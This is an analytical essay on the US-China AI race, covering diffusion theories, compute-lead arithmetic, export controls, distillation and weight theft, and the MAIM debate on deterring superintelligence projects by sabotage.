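The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy, which takes decades, and that inventing it first or dominating one new industry matters less. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to how widely Americans adopted machine tools and new manufacturing methods, helped by schools that trained many ordinary engineers. Japan overtook the United States in parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s, but American firms did better at spreading computers through the rest of the economy.

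In RAND's terms, Ding would expect the technology gap to close fairly quickly. He would also expect a better model to do little for deployment by itself, because firms need trained staff and new ways of working too, which makes runaway growth unlikely. Still, the United States has remained the richest large economy for more than a century, and Ding's history suggests that a country can stay ahead for generations while its rivals also grow rich and keep their independence.

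People who think diffusion matters disagree about which country is better at it. Ding has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. The Cipher Brief opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that China is probably ahead in spreading AI, noting that China leads in 66 of the 74 critical technologies tracked by an Australian research institute. But that tracker counts influential research papers, so it is poor evidence of how widely firms use the technology.

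Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, expects neither the United States nor China to win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he forecasts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States leads in the best models and the services built on them, and China leads in cheaper systems and in AI for machines and factories. He accepts that the United States has far more compute, but argues that an advantage in one area does not automatically carry over to another. He thinks the American decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China made a divided outcome more likely.

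Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, had earlier divided the AI race into several contests, including inventing AI, using it in the armed forces and the economy, and supplying it to other countries. They thought the United States had a narrow lead in inventing AI and a weaker position in the other contests. They pointed to China's "dark factories", which run around the clock without human workers.

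Kahl's two-power world would be unstable if, in RAND's model, a lead in technology strongly increased a lead in deployment and vice versa. In the earlier example, with closing rates of 0.2 and 0.3 and cross-effects of 0.3, if American technology is twice as good but China uses AI more widely, the United States eventually pulls ahead in both as long as China's advantage in deployment is less than about 2.3-fold. Above that, China eventually pulls ahead in both. Each power can keep its own lead only if the cross-effects are weak, or if skill with office software and skill with factory robots are separate enough that neither improves the other much. Sytsma's model can't test the second possibility because its economies produce only one kind of good.

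### Telling the views apart

Each view leads to different expectations about the next few years.

| View | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sytsma's diverging case | The gaps in technology, use and hardware all widen, and higher income leads to faster investment | One gap widens while the others close |
| Davidson's outgrowing case | The leader's growth speeds up every year, its share of world output heads past half, and it blocks sales that would help others catch up | Most new robots and factories appear outside the leading country |
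| Ding's diffusion theory | Productivity grows most where ordinary firms adopt AI and train people to use it, whoever has the best model | A small lead in models quickly produces a large lead in national income |
| Kahl's two powers | America stays ahead in models and services and China in robots and manufacturing, for many years | One country turns its strength in one field into a lead in the other |

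The evidence so far fits Kahl best. The American advantage in compute has been growing, the lag in models is still months, and China remains ahead in factory robots. But the early stages of divergence could look much the same. In the simulated runs where the gaps grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income was on average only 30% higher after 20 years. That is about 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, which few governments would recognise as the start of permanent dominance.

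## Can export controls and sanctions change the size of the lead?

Export controls have probably made the American lead several months longer than it would otherwise be, and tighter controls could add a few more. Chinese laboratories have still stayed close, because a follower can buy, rent, smuggle or manufacture chips, train its models on the leader's outputs, steal model weights and research secrets, or learn from published work. The United States concentrates on chips because, unlike ideas, they can be in only one place at a time.

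### What should seven times the compute be worth?

Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If China's compute grows at that rate too, China will reach today's American level once its own has grown sevenfold, which takes

12 × ln 7 / ln 5 ≈ 14.5 months

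The measured lag is only about six months. Compute grows 2.2-fold in that time, so China performs as if the United States had about twice as much compute as China, when it actually has about seven times as much. Chinese laboratories must therefore be getting about three times as much out of their compute as the calculation assumes.

Better algorithms could explain much of this. The calculation assumes that China needs as much compute to match an American model as the Americans used to build it. But algorithms become roughly three times as efficient each year, so a laboratory that builds the same model later needs less compute. If Chinese algorithms were always as good as American ones, each year would bring five times the compute and three times the efficiency, a 15-fold improvement. China would then make up a sevenfold disadvantage in about nine months.

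| American advantage in compute | Lag if China needs as much compute as the Americans used | Lag if China's algorithms are always as good |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| 7 times | 14.5 months | 9 months |
| 11 times | 18 months | 11 months |
| 16 times | 21 months | 12 months |

It is also unclear which row of the table applies. Wang's figure includes chips that serve customers, and the Institute for Progress's figure for the leading laboratories alone is 16. But the compute gap has been widening, so it was smaller when companies trained the models that evaluators are now testing. If it was fourfold then, and China's algorithms were as good as America's, the table gives the same six months that evaluators measure. Distillation and theft would then be needed, at most, to explain how China's algorithms kept up.

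The calculation also assumes that compute grows equally fast in both countries. If controls held China's growth to threefold a year, it would need 21 months instead of 14.5 to make up a sevenfold disadvantage, and the lead would keep growing. The measured lag is also uncertain. Compute clearly matters, but this calculation can't show how much of China's catching up comes from other sources.

### The rules in December 2026

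In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three will probably become law, but they had not yet done so. Together with the existing rules, they cover most of the ways China gets chips:

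| What China might obtain | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Older AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 | The Commerce Department reviews each proposed sale | In force since January 2026 |
| Newer chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell | The AI Overwatch Act would block sales for at least 18 months, whatever the president wants | Current policy already blocks sales; act pending |
| Chips rented in other countries | Suppliers need a licence if a data centre gives Chinese companies the power of more than about 750 H200s | In force since 19 November 2026 |
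| Smuggled chips | The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips | Pending |
| Chip-making machines | The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits, and impose them if talks fail | Dutch controls in force; act pending |

### Buying chips

In December 2025, President Trump relaxed the October 2022 chip controls and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for use in the United States, an independent laboratory there must test the chips, and the US government collects a 25% tariff as they pass through the country.

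Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million H200s and similar chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. These figures come from a congressional disclosure described in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. None of the approved chips had arrived by May. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

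Beijing was also restricting imports of the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August the Chinese government had begun to approve deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, one licence at a time. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

Neither government has published the total number delivered, but Nvidia's accounts allow an estimate. The company earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. In August it had described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If all the licensed chips sold in the quarter were H200s, at $25,000 to $30,000 each, China bought between 80,000 and 96,000,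 roughly a tenth of the number approved. The sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter.

Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At the same prices they would be worth at least $15 billion, so either the report is wrong or Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not give a reason.

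The H200 decision has therefore done little to shorten the lead so far. It could have shortened it more, because the Commerce Department's checks on buyers seem weak. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarizes a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix. The company's listed address was an empty building, and its owners had ties to an investment firm under US government restrictions.

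### Renting and smuggling

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally train a model on chips it could not legally buy, for example by logging in remotely to a data centre in Malaysia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asia in this way.

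According to the Institute for Progress's figures, rented and smuggled chips together make up more than two-fifths of China's compute. If Wang's estimate includes these chips in China's total, cutting off China's access to all of them would raise the American advantage in compute from seven times to almost 13 times. By the calculation above, that would add 3 to 4.5 months to the lead. Stopping only the rentals or only the smuggling would add less, particularly if Chinese companies switched to the other.

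The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parents. TechCrunch calculated that this limit equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek says training its 2024 V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips of similar power. That would take 750 chips about five months, and frontier models have since become much larger. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a company from training a frontier model at a single data centre.

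The rule is less suited to stopping uses other than large training runs. The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that are linked, so a company might rent 700 chips in each of 20 unconnected centres. It could not easily combine them for one large training run, but it could use them for experiments or to run finished models, and laboratories need a great deal of compute for both. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and the chips that run those systems can train language models too.

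Data-centre operators will have to do much of the enforcement. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters must check that an operator knows who owns its customers, and must treat missing information as a warning sign. A data centre that already serves large Chinese customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule may also face a court challenge. WilmerHale points out that the Commerce Department had asked Congress for power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. The AI Overwatch Act includes similar provisions and could settle the question.

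Smugglers usually order servers through a company in a third country, then send them on to China. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would be about 60,000 chips. One alleged smuggling ring may therefore have brought China almost as many advanced chips as the whole H200 policy. Newer chips get through too. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

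Tracking chips could make them harder to smuggle. Nvidia announced in late November that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to install software that reports the location of their Nvidia chips. Smugglers might disable the software, but the chips would then disappear from the record, and investigators would know which buyer to question. Nvidia and other companies had earlier objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

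### Making chips at home

China's chip factories lack the machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength short enough to print very small features in one pass. ASML has never shipped one to China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Chinese factories use ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. They can make fairly advanced chips by printing the same layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

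China also struggles to produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to run at full speed. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That percentage would halve even if Huawei's output stayed the same, provided Nvidia's doubled.

Export limits on chipmaking machines take years to have their full effect. The Dutch government has restricted exports of advanced DUV machines since 2023, but according to IO+, China's two main memory makers have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion. Maintenance gives the allies more leverage, because without ASML's engineers, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would begin to drop within 12 to 18 months.

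An early version of the MATCH Act would have banned this maintenance. Eastland reports that companies will now need only American permission for it. The Dutch government rejects the principle that Washington may decide what a Dutch company sells. ASML has said a full maintenance ban would cost it about 15% of its revenue. China could still get machines and spare parts from any ally that refused to take part, so these controls depend on governments that do not all share Washington's view of the danger.

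### Distillation

A laboratory that distils another company's model can use it to generate worked solutions to the problems its own model gets wrong, so the answers are more useful for training than ordinary text.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published some of the clearest evidence that distillation works well for small models. It tried two ways of improving a model with 32 billion parameters. Training by trial and error brought the model's score on a mathematics competition to 47%, while training on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, brought it to 73%. Because R1 is DeepSeek's own model, the experiment doesn't show how much Chinese companies take from American ones.

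In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the answers averaged 1,000 words, they would total 16 billion words, about a thousandth of the text on which a large model first trains. But 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its experiment. In the calculation above, better algorithms could account for much of China's catching up, so distillation's share could be much smaller than the half that the Institute for Progress estimates.

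American companies can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the reasoning behind a model's answers. They can't easily stop it altogether, because each question looks like one from an ordinary customer, and a Chinese laboratory can buy access through someone in another country. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distilling a model without permission is illegal, and to help American laboratories share information about suspects. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject. American developers also use distillation, so a law that defined the offence too broadly could hurt them.

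A company can prevent distillation by not releasing its model, but it would lose revenue that it needs to buy chips. If the model could speed up an American laboratory's research tenfold, however, the laboratory might earn more in the long run by keeping it to itself. Distillation may therefore help China much less during an intelligence explosion than it does now.

### Stolen weights and published ideas

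A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities its owner has not released. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so it fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of one gigabit a second can transmit it in a little over two hours. At a thousandth of that speed, the transfer would take three months, so a laboratory that limits the traffic leaving its computers has more time to notice a theft. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had started limiting this traffic.

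The best-documented thefts have involved research secrets. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how much such thefts have shortened the lead, and even the services may not know, because some thefts may have gone undetected.

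Export controls do little to prevent theft, which is already a crime. In January 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the list of controlled exports, but the government never enforced the rule. It took the weights off the list in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Chip controls limit what a country can gain by stealing a model. If China stole an American model but had a seventh of the compute, it could run only about a seventh as many copies. The stolen model would also fall another month behind every month, so to keep up, China would have to steal the next one or use the first to speed up its own research. Using it for research is the more serious threat to the lead, because one theft could then help China for a long time.

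American export rules generally do not cover published research, which anyone can read. Rivals can also learn what is possible from an announcement without technical details. OpenAI presented its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way, and described its own method in a paper.

Restricting publication would hurt American researchers too, because they also learn from Chinese work. The American company Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Laboratories in both countries have become more secretive without any new law. Anthropic says Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models private, as American ones already do.

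### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two ways the competition might look in 2028, by which time the company expects AI to have transformed the world.

In the first scenario, the United States stops smuggling, closes off foreign data centres, tightens limits on chip-making machines and blocks most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. China does not match a major American advance released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, the United States leaves these gaps open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China benefits more from them because it puts them to use faster.

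Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. In the calculation above, that advantage gives a lead of 11 to 18 months, so the lower half of Anthropic's range is plausible. A lead of 24 months would require 25 times China's compute if China had to match American compute in full, and 225 times if China's algorithms kept pace with American ones. A lead that long would probably also require China's research to slow down. Anthropic expects this, because laboratories with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so find fewer improvements.

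If capability doubles every four months, stretching the lead from six months to 18 would raise the leader's capability advantage from 2.8-fold to about 23-fold. Anthropic cites its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, as an example of the value of early access. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

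Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It competes with cheap Chinese models, needs the same scarce chips as their developers and would gain customers if Washington promoted American AI abroad. Its argument that chips matter has other support, though. Executives at several Chinese laboratories have said that export controls cause a chip shortage that holds them back. One called the effect of receiving more American chips "huge, really huge". These executives also have an interest, but it is opposed to Anthropic's, because they want to buy the chips.

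Anthropic says the competition has no finish line and that China could make up for weaker models by spreading them faster. It does not claim that a two-year lead would settle the competition, but it hopes a large lead would make China more willing to negotiate about safety.

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who stresses diffusion, criticizes the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He doubts that a larger American lead would make AI safer, and thinks tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China harder. He also rejects Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. He found that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through transport, communications and supply.

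Ding also cites an experiment by OpenAI in which three engineers built software without writing any of the code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. He expects similar adjustments to take far longer across a whole army or economy. His historical evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform armies within weeks. It is weaker evidence against a long lead in the models themselves, because export controls could produce such a lead even if nobody put the models to good use.

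### Have controls backfired?

Export controls have probably kept China further behind the United States than it would otherwise be, since more compute reliably produces better models. The most important comparison is with the lead that would exist without any controls, which nobody can observe. When the first controls took effect in October 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead, according to Chow. Four years later the lead is about six months. This is weak evidence that the controls failed, because the three years were an informal estimate and Epoch AI's measurements since 2023 put the average lag at seven months. The first rules were also weak, and until October 2023 Nvidia could legally sell China slightly modified versions of its best chips.

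A more serious criticism is that controls force China to build an industry it would otherwise have neglected. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has said the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a reason to argue this, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. But Chinese toolmakers do gain customers whenever ASML cannot sell.

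Export controls may speed up China's chip industry, but China began spending heavily on chips years before the United States imposed them. The H200 episode also suggests that Beijing wants to protect its chip makers whether or not Washington allows exports. If the United States lifted every restriction, Chinese companies would probably buy many more American chips, but their government would still push them towards Huawei.

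### When would controls matter most?

Ding argues that even if controls work in the short run, they may do more harm than good in the long run. Suppose they halve the number of chips China can get, but also make its own chips competitive in 2037 instead of 2042. If superintelligence arrives in 2029, the controls will have lengthened the American lead when it mattered most. If it arrives in 2039, China will have a mature chip industry that it would otherwise have lacked, and the United States will no longer be able to hold it back by withholding chips.

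Much of the disagreement about controls comes from disagreement about when AI will become powerful. Wang forecasts that Chinese chips will stay well behind for at least another decade, which supports the case for controls if superintelligence comes early. Ding expects AI to affect national power only after about a decade or more, and notes that people have predicted AGI is "two years away" for as long as he has worked on the subject.

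The measures also differ in how quickly they work. A data centre operator can cut off a Chinese customer in a day. A ban on new chips works more slowly, because China's existing chips will keep running for years. Limits on chipmaking machines are slower still, given the stockpiles. Once an intelligence explosion began, cutting off rented chips and access to American models might be the only measures fast enough to affect the outcome. The others would have to be in place years earlier.

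### What China can withhold

China can respond to chip controls by restricting materials that the United States needs. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside motors, missiles and many industrial machines. In 2025 it also produced about 80% of the world's natural graphite and 99% of the world's newly made low-purity gallium, which goes into some chips and radar systems, according to American government estimates cited in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

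In December 2024, China responded to tighter American chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it announced rules under which foreign companies would need its permission to sell many products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny for advanced chips. These measures helped force Washington to back down in that year's trade war. The two governments agreed a truce, and China suspended both the ban and the new rules.

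A cut-off could delay new chips and data centres, but existing data centres would keep running, so it would not directly shorten the American lead. It would also harm car makers, arms manufacturers and other industries unrelated to AI, which would press the government to give in. China's main hope is therefore to have the controls relaxed. Trump approved the H200 about five weeks after the truce, though Nvidia had also lobbied him for months. In November 2026 he suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

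Cutting off rare earths would hurt China too, just as chip controls hurt the United States. Other countries would have more reason to open mines and refineries, which would weaken China's hold on the market over time. China would also lose the truce, which protects its exports from higher American tariffs. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* says Beijing's best option is to work through Trump and avoid new limits on rare earths.

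China's leverage did not prevent the November rule on rented chips. Its commerce ministry said the rule broke an understanding between the two leaders, and threatened to respond. Yet on 24 November, five days after the rule took effect, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Its suspension of the rare-earth rules runs until 10 January. Both suspensions are due to end before 17 February, when foreign data centres must have licences for their large Chinese customers, so China can still retaliate before the American rule takes full effect.

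## Would the state that is behind attack or sabotage first?

An open attack on a nuclear-armed leader looks unlikely, because the follower would risk its own destruction to stop something that might never happen. Covert sabotage of the leader's data centres is more plausible, and a delay of six months could erase a six-month lead. The follower is most tempted to attack or sabotage when it believes the lead is about to become permanent and there is still time to prevent it.

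### Why fight now?

In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things that both sides want. If both know roughly how likely each is to win, they could divide whatever they are fighting over according to those odds and avoid the destruction. Fearon argued that such deals fail mainly because states hide how strong and determined they are, or because one of them can't trust the other to keep the bargain.

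Trust matters most when the balance of power is about to shift. Suppose the United States and China are bargaining over future influence worth 100. The United States would have an 80% chance of winning a war today and a 99% chance next year, once it has superintelligence. War reduces each side's payoff by 10. If they stay at peace, each side's share matches its chance of winning a war, and the shares agreed next year last.

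| | United States gets | China gets |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 70 | 10 |
| Peace today, new bargain next year | 99 | 1 |
| Peace, if the United States promises China 15 and keeps its word | 85 | 15 |

China gets 10 by fighting and 1 by waiting, so it fights. Both countries would do better if the United States promised China 15 next year and kept its promise. But nothing would make it do so, because war would by then be worth −9 to China, and China could not credibly threaten one. To prevent the war, the United States would have to give up something it could not take back, such as part of its lead. If it shared enough technology to hold its own chance of winning at 85%, China could expect 15 next year and would have no reason to attack.

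China's choice also depends on how sure it is that the shift will happen. If it thought there was only a 30% chance, waiting would be worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 20, or 14.3, which is more than it could get by fighting. With these numbers, it would attack only if it thought the shift was more than about 53% likely.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, suggests that the United States could make a promise more binding by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would restrict itself this way. China would also need a way to check that no copy of the AI lacked the rule.

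States have started preventive wars to stop a rival from becoming stronger. But the best-known preventive attacks on nuclear programmes, such as Israel's air strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, hit countries that had no nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's programme before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it.

Rendall and colleagues think that leaders with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes such an attack more or less likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, their answer is that AI could lead to war if people believe in powerful AI. This leaves AI experts with an awkward choice, in the newsletter's view,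 because explaining to a government how much AI could change the world might also give it a reason to attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this fear to keep the peace. They argue that a state would be in danger if its rival built superintelligence, whether or not the rival kept control of it. Each state would therefore threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, and each would hold back its own project because it expected the other to carry out the threat. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

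The sabotage would begin with small steps, which give the other side a chance to stop:

| Step | What the attacker does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the project and steals its plans | Spies in the laboratory or access to its computers |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupts a training run, or pays criminals to cut cables and damage power connections | Access to the right systems, or people nearby |
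| Open cyber attack | Shuts down data centres or destroys chips | Flaws in many different systems |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroys buildings and power supplies | Weapons that can reach them, and a willingness to risk war |
| Wider attacks | Hits targets unrelated to AI | The same, on a larger scale |

Delaney's version of the list also includes killing leading researchers. Its top entry is nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would destroy electronics over a wide area.

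For the threat to work, China would have to notice that an American project had crossed a line, have an effective way to attack it, and be willing to face the American response. The United States would have to know where the line was and believe that China would act. It would also need some assurance that China would leave its data centres alone if it stopped, because otherwise it would gain nothing by stopping.

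China probably already has the means to take the first steps toward sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. They also point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks against it, so the agencies could start without a new theory of superintelligence.

### Where is the line?

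Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at thousands of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. But laboratories are automating research a little at a time. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, and it would be hard to name the percentage at which a rival should attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this to salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response.

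Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyber attack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no country has used one to take down the American power grid. This is a good argument against the claim that every line must be exact. But a government has little reason to come close to attacking the power grid, whereas AI companies improve their models every week to win customers and could cross a vague line without meaning to.

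MIRI also thinks that drawing the line at automated research would be too late, because once thousands of systems are improving one another, a weapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal might soon follow. It suggests drawing the line at the factories that make advanced chips, or at the large data centres needed to train frontier models. These are much easier to see, but they also serve the ordinary economy, so the agreement would delay many useful applications.

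Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang underestimate how hard it is to follow a rival's progress. Even a model's own developers can't reliably predict how good it will be at finding software flaws, according to MIRI, and later training may add unexpected abilities.

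Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat only works if the state making it can already see what its rival is doing. To get the first inspectors in, a state might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, fears that uncertainty would make each side too quick to attack. In an earlier essay with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, he warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information is dangerous but say the danger comes from the race itself, since states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. That is probably true of covert sabotage but less clear for strikes on data centres,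 which a declared policy could make seem more normal. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to become more accepting of attempts to disrupt a bid for superintelligence.

### How much would sabotage achieve?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. If a laboratory saves a copy of its model every day and discovers after three weeks that someone has corrupted the training, it can go back to the last good copy and lose three weeks of work. Attacks on chips may reach only some of them, since different companies run different equipment. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them without stopping either one.

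A state six months behind may only need to delay the leader. One six-month setback would put the two level if the follower carried on as before, but the leader would probably retaliate. If sabotage slowed both countries to half speed, the capability gap would stay the same, but the follower would need 12 months instead of six to close it.

An exchange of attacks on data centres could leave China worse off. Suppose the United States has 70 data centres and China has 10 of the same size, roughly the sevenfold advantage that Dan Wang estimates. If each country destroys five of the other's, the United States has 65 left and China has five, so the American advantage grows from sevenfold to thirteenfold. China would have to do much more damage than it suffered to gain from such an exchange.

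Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that the threat would make a determined state stop. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, since the project is gone in both cases. A state might therefore keep going and hope that the attack fails. This argument is strongest if the state making the threat demands an end to all advanced AI. If it objects only to fully automated research, a state that gives in can keep its other AI projects, and one that refuses may lose those too.

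The leader can also protect its project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggest that it could put data centres underground or spread a model's training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that moving or hardening them would slow the leader down. Mazarr thinks the follower would have to hit hundreds of targets, which neither country could do on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. But the follower may need to hit fewer if the most advanced research takes place in a few very large data centres.

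Better security hinders theft and sabotage, but it also makes it harder for the rival to see that nothing alarming is happening. Delaney observes that a supporter of MAIM might therefore want American laboratories to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, and to build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. A government that wanted to keep China from stealing model weights would want the strongest security.

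### The risk of escalation

A state would lose less from sabotage than from war, but sabotage could start a war. In the earlier example, suppose sabotage has a 50% chance of keeping next year's balance at 80/20. On average, that is worth 9.5 more to China than waiting. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 for China, sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of causing one is below 9.5%. If nuclear war would be ten times as bad, the chance has to be below about 1%. Corrupting a training run could perhaps meet that limit, but a missile strike on Texas hardly could.

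Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite essentially this policy as proof that vague threats work. If the policy works, it may also deter the larger cyber attacks that their proposal depends on.

According to Wildeford and Delaney, seven features made nuclear deterrence stable. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and both sides understand what will follow. They think deterrence by sabotage clearly lacks four of these features and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja object that the comparison is unfair, because a state would sabotage a project before it became dangerous instead of retaliating afterwards. They add that it could do so without anyone knowing who was responsible. Secrecy makes retaliation less likely, but if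 the United States blamed an accident or the wrong country, it would not learn that it had crossed a line China had set.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal, MAIM, to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison is weak evidence of what China would dare to do to the United States. Mazarr adds that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM requires a first strike to remain possible.

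Delaney has tried to put numbers on the argument:

1. There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
2. If so, there is a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
3. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same figures imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage and a 17% chance that it happens and the United States carries on anyway, which may be the most dangerous outcome. These are one researcher's judgements, and the second estimate, 0.6, seems high given how much China would risk. Still, they show that sabotage can be fairly likely even if it probably won't produce a stable balance.

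### A short lead cuts both ways

A six-month lead gives the follower less reason to attack than a lead of several years, because the follower can hope to catch up. It has reason to fear a six-month lead only if AI is improving very fast, and then it has little time to notice and respond. The table shows both effects for a lead that stays at six months.

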